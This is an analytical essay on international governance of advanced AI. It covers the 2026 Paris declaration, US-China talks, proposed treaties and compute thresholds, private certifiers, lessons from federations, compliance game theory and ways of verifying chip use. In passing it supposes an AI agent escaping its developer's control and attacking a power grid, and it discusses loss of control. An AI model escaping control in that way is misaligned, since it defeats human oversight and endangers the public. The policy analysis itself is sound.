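President Emmanuel Macron hosted the meeting that produced the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026). Accounts of who signed differ. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists six countries and ten companies. The text in *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) lists nine of each, adding Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone and omitting the Japanese company Sakana AI. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral are on both lists. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the discussion, but the United States did not sign. Neither did China, Google or Meta.

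In the declaration, developers promised to build mechanisms that can shut a model down, including during training and internal use, and to support independent testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers, and everyone agreed to publish non-sensitive test results in a standard format. The declaration sets no shared limit on risk and no deadlines. Its firmest-sounding promise is "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, which requires little where an authority has set none. A regulator might treat a company's broken public promise as deception, but the declaration's loose wording would make this hard to prove.

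The United States and China have started with narrower measures. After a summit in September 2026, Washington announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). After the two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) noted that no written statement from the talks included this. In its account, China said only that AI should remain "always under human control", according to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

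These statements do not limit what either country may train, but the incident channel could still be useful without penalties. If an AI agent escapes its developer's control and attacks a power grid, both governments benefit from learning quickly that it was an accident. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963 for a similar reason. Keeping the channel open is close to a coordination problem, since a government that stopped answering would also lose its own source of warnings.

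On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework for AI risks with independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). He cannot oblige them to do so, but the UN Security Council could. In 2004 it required every country to pass laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons out of the hands of terrorists and other private groups, without waiting for countries to ratify a treaty. However, the United States and China can each veto a similar resolution on AI.

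### Trading only with certified countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues, proposes an International AI Organization that would set minimum standards and certify countries whose laws and regulators met them. National regulators would inspect companies. The plan borrows from the Financial Action Task Force's inspections, and it makes certification a condition of market access. To be certified, a country would have to ban imports of products that rely on AI from uncertified countries, and it could also have to stop exporting specialised chips to them.

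*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews this and other plans before proposing its own treaty. According to the paper, Trager and colleagues' plan would require a company to have a licence to train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations, and firms that rent out computing power could refuse customers without one. Any country could join by meeting the standards, which the organisation would update. A country that fell behind would risk losing its certificate and the trade that came with it.

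Aviation already has a system like this. The US Federal Aviation Administration checks whether a foreign country's aviation authority meets international safety standards. If the authority fails, the country's airlines cannot add flights to the United States. Mexico failed in May 2021 and regained its rating in September 2023, after changing its aviation law.

AI products would be harder to stop than planes. Customs officers can test a refrigerator for CFCs, but they cannot tell whether an engineer designed a car part with an uncertified model. If most goods come to involve AI at some stage, a trade ban would have to cover either nearly all trade or a short list of products that depend heavily on AI, such as online AI services. A ban would also do little about a model whose weights anyone can download.

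### Permission that depends on audits

Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional AI safety treaty, under which companies could keep developing large models unless audits found an unacceptable risk. Government AI safety institutes would set a computing threshold and revise it as methods improved. They would test each model above the threshold during training, with access to its internal workings as well as its answers. If they judged the risk unacceptable, the government concerned would have to make the developer pause. Accredited private firms could audit the developer's security and management.

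The treaty would cover military as well as civilian models, and both the United States and China would have to join for it to be effective. To check for undeclared training, governments would require cloud companies to identify their customers and report how much computing power they used. They would also track chip sales, look for data centres by satellite and by their electricity use, and inspect sites. Scholefield and colleagues rank the methods by feasibility, with customs and financial records first and devices built into the chips last.

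Under some proposals, inspections would happen only when another country suspected a violation. The Chemical Weapons Convention has allowed such inspections since 1997, but no member requested one in the treaty's first 25 years. Accusing another government is a serious diplomatic step, and an inspection that finds nothing embarrasses the accuser. Routine inspections of every large data centre would not require an accusation, but they would cost more and put trade secrets at greater risk.

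Each government would enforce the rules on its own territory, and the plan is less specific about what happens if one refuses to impose a pause. Scholefield and colleagues think trade and shared benefits are the most promising incentives, but the treaty's listed provisions include neither. Choosing who does the testing is also difficult, because institutes may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models developed in their own countries. Other members would then have to accept the results of an institute that is judging its own national champion.

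### Chips in exchange for safeguards

Some proposals would apply the idea of conditional grants internationally, sharing chips or other benefits of AI with countries that accept safety rules. Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) is named after Atoms for Peace, President Dwight Eisenhower's programme for sharing civilian nuclear technology. Under the plan, member countries would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits, especially with countries that would otherwise miss out, and act together to stop outsiders from undercutting them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 contains a similar bargain, under which countries without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them and accept inspections, and other members help them with civilian nuclear power.

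Such a group would attract countries that need chips, and suppliers could change the conditions before each new shipment without amending a treaty. How well the sanction works depends on whether a country receives chips or access to computers. A country that has received a warehouse of chips can keep using them for years after breaking its promise. If it instead gets access to computers in another member's territory, the supplier can end the access in a day and see roughly how much computing power the country uses.

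The offer would do much less to bring in the United States, which designs most of the leading chips, or China, which is building up its own industry. Some researchers suggest that the leading AI countries might still like such a plan because it would help their firms win customers abroad. That would give them a reason to fund the benefits, but not to accept inspectors.

### Ceilings and joint laboratories

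Other plans would stop private companies from training the most powerful models. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil drafted a treaty on dangerous AI whose members would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review its computing threshold. They separately proposed letting only a multinational consortium train models above a higher threshold. Tolga Bilge's draft treaty would set up a joint laboratory and also ban everyone, including the laboratory, from exceeding a final ceiling. The campaign group PauseAI wants an international agency and would start with an agreement between the United States and China.

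A joint laboratory resembles a referral, since governments would hand one activity to a common body and give up their own right to license it. The laboratory could share the benefits of its models among members and attract researchers whom an inspection agency might struggle to hire. But it would also concentrate the most dangerous work in one place, under the control of whichever governments ran it. Scholefield and colleagues would not exempt such a body from audits.

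| Rule or proposal | Training operations | What applies above that level |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil | 10²¹ | Treaty controls; above 10²⁴, only the consortium could train |
| Bilge | 10²³ | Only the joint laboratory could train; nobody above 2.5 × 10²⁵ |
| Trager and colleagues | 10²⁴ | Licence |
| PauseAI | 10²⁵ | Approval by an international agency |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Testing, risk reduction and incident reports |
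| California, New York and Illinois | 10²⁶ | Incident reports, and a safety plan for the largest developers |

The highest figure is 100,000 times the lowest. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ operations to train, so it would have needed the joint laboratory under Bilge's plan but fallen far below the threshold in California's law.

Any fixed computing threshold also goes out of date. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) puts the yearly improvement in the efficiency of training methods at around 400 per cent. If the computing needed for a given ability fell to a quarter each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations now would take 10²⁶ ÷ 4³, or about 1.6 × 10²⁴, in three years. A regulator that wanted to keep catching models of that ability would have to lower the threshold more than sixtyfold. But the largest developers are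 training bigger models, so a regulator that cared only about the frontier would have to raise it. A treaty therefore needs to specify whether its threshold is meant to catch models of a given ability or only those at the frontier. Some researchers would review the threshold every couple of months, much faster than governments can ratify amendments.

Enforcing a ceiling is also harder than enforcing a duty to test, because a country that exceeds the ceiling may gain a model that nobody else has. Members could cut off its chip supply or impose sanctions, but if those failed, the only remaining option would be force.

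### Starting with a framework

A framework convention would let governments agree on aims and institutions first and add specific duties later in protocols. José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas favour this for AI because separate treaties on separate risks could conflict. The 1985 ozone convention set no limits, but the Montreal Protocol followed two years later. The 1992 climate convention led to the Kyoto Protocol, which did much less than Montreal. To avoid an empty framework, Villalobos and Maas propose listing the planned protocols at the start, with a timetable for negotiating them, and settling early how to check compliance.

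A non-binding approach would build on the G7, the UN, the AI safety institutes and the standards bodies. Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick expect mostly declarations and shared norms in the near future, because the United States, China and the EU regulate so differently and treaties take so long to negotiate. The Paris Call fits that expectation. It somewhat resembles a model law but doesn't give legislatures a text they could enact.

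### Is it too early for a treaty?

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. A bad treaty could be worse than a bad statute, because a parliament can repeal a statute without anyone else's consent. Ball points out that thresholds written before late 2024 missed the first reasoning models, which were plainly at the frontier but got much of their ability from further training after the initial run.

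An AI treaty could keep numbers out of its text and let a technical committee tighten thresholds and tests without a new ratification, as the Montreal Protocol's members can do with its limits. Governments could also begin with duties they already understand, such as the security and management audits that other dangerous industries have long undergone.

However, careful drafting cannot make up for the lack of a reliable safety test. The British AI safety institute has acknowledged that its evaluations cannot certify a model as safe. A model that scores poorly on a test of dangerous biological knowledge is probably safe in that respect, but one that scores well might still be no help to an amateur in a laboratory. Luca Righetti, an AI policy researcher, would therefore start with the evidence that would persuade a government to intervene, such as a controlled trial of whether non-experts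 can complete the laboratory work with the model's help. Miotti and Wasil would instead make developers prove that their models are safe, though they accept that nobody yet knows how to do this fully. Until one of these approaches works, a treaty that relies on a threshold score will sometimes stop harmless models and let dangerous ones through.

Critics also fear that one global rule would end useful experiments. Regulators learn from each other's mistakes, and if every country adopts the same poor test, nobody can see that another works better. A treaty could address this by setting the required result, such as a limit on how much a model may help an amateur build a weapon, and letting countries use different tests. It would then need a way to compare the tests. Experiments can also harm people elsewhere, since people in every country might suffer if one country tried requiring nothing.

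Many governments worry that a treaty would help countries that refuse to sign it. If American developers paused for months of testing and Chinese developers did not, the United States could lose its lead without the world becoming much safer. A minimum-participation clause naming both countries would prevent this, but it would not protect either from secret cheating. The seriousness of that danger depends on whether dangerous training continues to require large numbers of chips, which investigators can look for. As training methods become more efficient, reaching a given level of ability will take fewer chips and be easier to hide.

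Some evidence supports the doubt about feasibility. More than two years after it opened for signature, the Council of Europe's convention has one ratification, and it requires much less than any of the proposed safety treaties. But a treaty can take effect quickly when a few powerful governments want it. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water in August 1963, and it took effect that October. They had been discussing a test ban for years, and the Cuban missile crisis had frightened them the previous autumn.

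Scholefield and colleagues likewise suspect that a treaty on AI may have to wait until the public has seen concrete harm. They want companies to report incidents in the meantime so that evidence accumulates. They are probably right about the politics, but waiting may be dangerous if the first clear evidence is a very large disaster. Governments could reduce that risk by drafting treaty texts and training inspectors before anyone is ready to sign.

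### Private certifiers instead of governments

Ball thinks traditional regulators would adapt too slowly and would place too much power in one agency. The 2025 paper proposes instead that a government authorise several private bodies to certify frontier developers. Developers that chose to join would have to meet a higher standard of care in return for protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. The certifiers would compete on cost, technical standards and ways of checking compliance. They would examine the whole company, because individual models change almost weekly and may soon be a poor unit to regulate.

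Unlike a treaty, this arrangement can begin in one country, and its certifiers can revise their standards without a diplomatic conference. Several governments could authorise the same certifier, which would bring some uniformity across borders without a common statute. The incentive to seek certification, however, depends on courts making developers pay for harm. A country where such lawsuits rarely succeed has little to offer in exchange for certification. Protecting developers from liability also leaves victims of a disaster to bear part of their losses, including victims in countries that never agreed to the arrangement.

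Competition between certifiers could also let developers choose the most lenient one. Ball's plan guards against a race to the bottom by having the government oversee the private bodies, so it still relies on a competent regulator. Natorski's study of AI diplomacy up to mid-2025 found that companies and other private groups took part widely, but governments still set the agenda and decided how to carry out the results. This suggests that governments will not readily hand AI governance over to private groups, though the study is better evidence about negotiations than about safety work inside laboratories, where companies make most of the decisions.

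Countries that register ships have long let private companies, called classification societies, inspect many of them, and owners can choose which society to use. In December 1999 the tanker *Erika*, which an Italian society had certified as seaworthy, broke apart and spilled oil along the coast of Brittany. French courts later convicted the society along with the ship's owner, its manager and the oil company Total. European governments kept the private inspectors, but the EU tightened its supervision of them and required more inspections of foreign ships in its ports.

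## Which lessons from federations carry over to advanced AI

No government has tried any of the treaties researchers have proposed for advanced AI, so the record of federations is some of the best evidence on how such rules might work. That evidence applies only as far as frontier AI resembles cheques, trucks or drinking ages, and frontier AI differs from them in four ways.

### Four features of frontier AI

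A few countries and companies hold most of the world's AI computing capacity. According to *Geopolitics of AI*, by the research group Epoch AI, 72 per cent of AI computing capacity since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips made in China. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71 per cent of the world's capacity at the end of 2025. However, Epoch AI notes that most capacity probably does not go to frontier laboratories. A rule that covered only today's leading developers would therefore leave plenty of chips for a newcomer to rent.

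Chip production is even more concentrated. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, fabricates almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI (2026), which publishes a yearly index of AI progress. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) adds that only three firms make the fast memory these chips need, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. No federation had a lever like this over trucks or alcohol. The lever may weaken, though, as Chatham House argues in *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) that better training methods and a growing grey market have already undermined the idea of chips as a permanent choke point.

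Advanced AI also changes quickly. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, and Ball estimates that better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability by about three-quarters a year. Australia's defamation laws went fifteen years before their first major revision, and a computing threshold left unchanged for that long would be useless.

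An engineered virus, or an AI system that escaped its developer's control, would threaten every country, including the one responsible, whereas a badly loaded truck in Western Australia endangers people on that state's roads. A country that refuses to adopt the rules is therefore more dangerous than a holdout in most federal schemes. The shared threat also gives a government a selfish reason not to race, which South Dakota did not have when it competed for Citibank.

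### How each method fares

No method transfers unchanged to rules between countries.

| Method | Few countries that matter | Concentrated chip supply | Fast change | Harm across borders | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model law | Few legislatures to persuade | Does not use it | Texts drift at each revision | Any country can repeal at others' expense | Fails alone |
| Applied law | Neither rival would adopt the other's statute | Does not use it | Automatic updates help | Does not prevent exit | Transfers with changes, for technical rules |
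| Referral | No common legislature to receive the power | Does not use it | One text would help | Would bind all, if it existed | Fails |
| Compact | Can name essential members | Can make chips a benefit of membership | Needs a body that updates the numbers | Members owe each other duties | Transfers with changes |
| Mutual recognition | Few regulators to trust | Does not use it | Each new test reopens the comparison | The weakest approver endangers all | Approvals fail; test results transfer with changes |
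| Conditional grant | Too small to sway the two leaders | Chips can replace money | Suppliers can revise terms before each shipment | Reaches only countries that want the offer | Transfers with changes, for other countries |

A model law cannot be the binding part of an international rule, because each government could repeal a duty that mostly protects foreigners. It is still useful for implementing a treaty that binds governments, because developers in every country that enacted it would have the same duty.

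Applied laws look unworkable for AI, since neither the US Congress nor China's legislature would adopt the other's statute along with all its later amendments. But countries already accept automatic updates on narrow technical subjects. Under the 1974 International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea, most technical amendments take effect on a set date unless more than a third of the members, or members with at least half the world's merchant tonnage, object in time. An AI treaty could update its computing thresholds and test settings the same way.

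Interstate compacts carry over best because, like treaties, they are binding agreements between governments. A referral of powers needs a legislature that can receive them, and most countries share none. Compact drafters learned to name the members whose participation is essential and to write down the terms for leaving. But the US Supreme Court can enforce compacts, as it did when it made Nebraska pay Kansas for taking more water than their compact allowed, whereas members of an AI treaty would have to impose any penalty themselves.

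Recognising other countries' approvals of AI models would fail because one lenient regulator could let a dangerous model into every country. Recognising their test results is more promising once governments have agreed on the tests, and Scholefield and colleagues expect a treaty to need this. When they wrote in 2025, China had no official AI safety institute, though other researchers had identified five Chinese bodies that together did similar work. The treaty's members would therefore have to decide whose results to accept.

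Offers of chips could bring other countries into a scheme that the two leading countries have joined, but would do little to bring in those two.

### A worked design

Suppose governments combined the features of federations that carry over to AI. Each member would enact the same short law. It would require any developer planning a training run above a threshold to declare the run, let inspectors test how useful the model is for making biological weapons, and stop if the result exceeded an agreed limit.

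The treaty would take effect only once the United States, China and the governments that control the supply of advanced chips had joined. These include Taiwan, which China does not recognise as a country. Trade negotiators avoided the same problem by admitting Taiwan to the World Trade Organization as a customs territory in January 2002, three weeks after China joined.

A technical body would update the threshold. Washington and Beijing would probably each insist on a veto, which could keep an outdated threshold in force. The agreement could prevent this by halving the threshold every six months, roughly Ball's rate of improvement in methods, unless the body agreed otherwise. If either country vetoed a change, the halving would continue. If methods improved more slowly than that, the schedule would cover harmless models, so both countries would have a reason to keep negotiating.

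Members would sell advanced chips and large-scale cloud computing only to each other, and would keep non-members' AI services off their markets. A country could leave on twelve months' notice. Deliveries of new chips would stop on the day it gave notice, and inspectors would stay for the full year.

Would a government keep to this? As a rough test, it complies if

*p* × *L* > *G*,

where *p* is the chance that the others detect a violation, *L* is the loss from exclusion and *G* is the gain from defecting. All the numbers below are invented.

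| Case | Gain | Expected loss if detected | Detection needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10 | 40 | Above 25% |
| Smuggling replaces a third of the lost chips | 10 | 26.7 | Above 37.5% |
| Members impose the penalty only half the time | 10 | 20 | Above 50% |
| Defecting brings a lasting military lead | 60 | 40 | No rate is enough |
| The same lead, with a 10% risk of a disaster costing 500 | 60 − 50 = 10 | 40 | Above 25% |

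#### What moves the gain

How much governments would gain from a binding common rule depends on how much each expects to win by getting ahead and how much it fears the consequences of racing. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two countries that can each race towards superintelligence or pause, and assumes that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. If both governments think losing control would do them little harm, the only stable outcome is a race, especially when the two are nearly level. If they expect more harm, both prefer a joint pause, but each may race for fear that the other will. If they expect enough harm, each pauses whatever the other does. In some cases, the leader pauses and the country behind races because it sees a chance to overtake.

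Roussel and colleagues cite open letters and opinion polls as signs that people increasingly fear a loss of control. But polls do not measure what a defence ministry believes. A government that fears its rival's models but trusts its own would still see a gain of 60.

#### What moves the loss

Exclusion would badly hurt a country with no chip industry, but the loss to China is harder to judge. Nvidia's share of the Chinese market for data-centre AI chips fell to 34 per cent in the first half of 2026, while Huawei's reached 28 per cent, according to TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). Chinese chips together now have more than half of the home market, but Nvidia still dominates the training of the strongest models, according to Li's *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (2026).

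China is less independent than market shares suggest. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 per cent by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. A treaty that opened up chip sales could therefore be worth a lot to Beijing. But excluding a country can deprive it only of what it would otherwise get, and American export controls already keep Nvidia's best chips out of China.

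Other supplies reduce the loss further. In January 2026 the United States began considering licences for sales to China of the H200, an older Nvidia chip, and IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that this policy could allow up to a million sales. Epoch AI's middle estimate is that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought in chips equivalent to about 660,000 H100s (an Nvidia chip from 2022), with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle estimate is roughly a third of China's total computing capacity.

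The threat of exclusion is weakest against the United States. Taiwan and the Netherlands would have to stop supplying American companies, and neither government is likely to do that to a country it relies on for its defence. The other members would probably grant an exemption, as they did over the minimum tax.

#### Deterrence without exclusion

The two leading countries could still deter each other by threatening to resume the race. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) works through an example with assumed payoffs. Each country gets 2.5 if both pause, 3.2 if it secretly pulls ahead and the other doesn't respond, and 1 if both race. When the other country detects the cheating in time, it resumes development and both end up racing. The average payoff from cheating is 3.2 × (1 − *p*) + 1 × *p*, where *p* is the chance of timely detection. This falls below 2.5 once *p* passes about 32 per cent.

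This needs no court, but at that rate of detection a country that cheated would still succeed about two times in three. If both countries insisted on catching nine cheats in ten, monitoring in Gan's example would cost each more than three times what it gained from the pause. Gan also points out that a mutual race remains a stable outcome, so a workable agreement may still fail if neither side trusts the other to keep it.

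The agreement also becomes harder to maintain with time. Stocks of chips keep growing during a pause, so a secret programme that starts later can catch up faster. In the example, a country six months behind needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped if it starts cheating at once, 8.6 months if it starts a year into the pause, and 5.7 months if it starts after two years. The other side has less time to react and needs more monitoring, and after about 19 months the monitoring costs more than the pause is worth.

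Halving the cost of monitoring moves that date to about month 32. If the follower has as much computing power as the leader, it can catch up in 4.4 months and the agreement cannot work at all. These results depend on Gan's assumptions, including that computing power doubles every six months. World computing capacity is growing more slowly than that, though the top laboratories' share has grown faster.

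### Checking what the chips are doing

To verify a limit on training, inspectors would have to track new chips, find hidden ones and check how the declared ones are used. Koopmanschap and Barten think finding hidden chips is the hardest part.

Tracking can start at the few factories that make the chips, but someone must then find out where the chips go. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* describes a Georgetown University study of five ways to locate them. Only physical inspections and timed signals met the study's requirements. With timed signals, a trusted server contacts the chip and measures how long the reply takes. Light covers about 200 kilometres of optical fibre in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds is at most 200 kilometres away. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, timed signals always found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as inspections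 did.

A bill before the US Congress, the Chip Security Act, would require exporters to verify where their chips are. In March 2026 the industry's trade association called the idea "potentially infeasible". However, Nvidia's representatives told Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, that the company could verify locations, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible* (2026). But a chip's location does not show how it is used. A chip in Singapore might serve an American company's cloud customers or belong to a training cluster with ties to China, according to an article in Tech Policy Press.

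Researchers have traced about 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. They think further work could trace much of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. Satellites can usually spot a site with 10,000 H100s, which draws about 10 megawatts, by its cooling equipment. The cooling equipment for 1,000 H100s looks like a hospital's or a hotel's, and 100 H100s fit in a shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. The estimate that satellites can usually spot sites with 10,000 H100s comes from one study of public data, and spy agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

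An H100 performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training. A hidden site with 10,000 of them would need about a month to reach 10²⁵ operations, the EU's threshold, and about ten months to reach 10²⁶, the threshold in the American state laws. After three more years of improvement at Ball's rate, about 160 chips could train a model as capable as today's 10²⁶-operation model in ten months, and satellites would not detect them.

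For declared sites, Aaron Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would require continuous checks, including measurements of power, heat and network traffic. Monitoring would cover groups of chips as small as 16 H100s. The draft also suggests limiting the speed of the links between chips, since chips exchange far more data when training a large model than when answering users' questions. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes another technique, in which a developer could save copies of a model at intervals and inspectors could re-run the declared training between two of them to see whether the result matched.

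Inspections can expose commercial and military secrets, and *Against racing to AGI* (2025) treats limiting such leaks as a central research problem. Inspections could also become harder if developers learn to spread one training run across many small sites. But better technology could help inspectors too, and *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers chips that check compliance themselves. If these chips reported violations almost immediately, a government that cheated would have only hours to gain a decisive lead.

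Rival governments have not yet run such a system. Koopmanschap and Barten assess only whether it is technically feasible, and leave open how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

### Holdouts, delay and rivalry

A federation can tolerate a state that refuses to adopt a truck safety rule, but a single country that trained dangerous models could defeat the purpose of an AI rule. Its refusal would also give every other country a reason to leave the agreement.

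Agreement is easier when few parties are essential. If each had an even chance of joining, independently of the others, two would both join one time in four, and ten would all join less than one time in a thousand. But with only two, each could demand large concessions for signing. The number of essential countries will also grow if dangerous models become cheaper to train. Chip controls can delay this but probably not prevent it.

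Adoption may also take too long, since even popular schemes have often needed years to spread through a federation. Inspectors may not have that long if the computing needed for a dangerous model keeps falling quickly. A treaty between a few countries needs fewer votes, but an American president still needs two-thirds of the Senate to approve it.

Governments can sometimes apply a treaty before ratifying it. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade governed much of world trade from 1948 until the World Trade Organization replaced it in 1995, although almost all its members only applied it provisionally. Narrow rules would also be quicker to agree on. The United States and China are more likely to agree on how to declare large training runs and report accidents than on how AI should treat political speech. A narrow treaty would leave many harms to national law, including those from models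 below the threshold.

The United States and China are also rivals with no common court. In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) acknowledge that federal checks and balances depend on institutions able to divide power, and they leave authoritarian systems to a separate inquiry. A Chinese regulator that found a violation by a state-backed developer would have little protection if the Communist Party wanted the model.

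Arms control shows that rivals can inspect each other. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991 and let each other's inspectors onto their bases. No court enforced the treaty, and it lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile. Missiles are easier to count than training runs, and by 1987 both sides had more than they needed. The comparison with AI is closest if rival governments come to see more powerful models as dangerous to themselves.

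A uniform rule can also be wrong for every member at once, and it is hard to correct when no country is trying anything else. Members could set a date on which the common rule expires unless they renew it, as Australian states did with company law. But a government could then leave without notice or penalty by refusing to renew, and developers might stop preparing for the rule as the date approached.

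The treaty could limit that risk by letting the test and its pass mark lapse after two years unless members renewed them, while keeping the duties to declare training runs and admit inspectors in force. A poor test would then expire by default, and members could still see what the others were training while they argued about a replacement.
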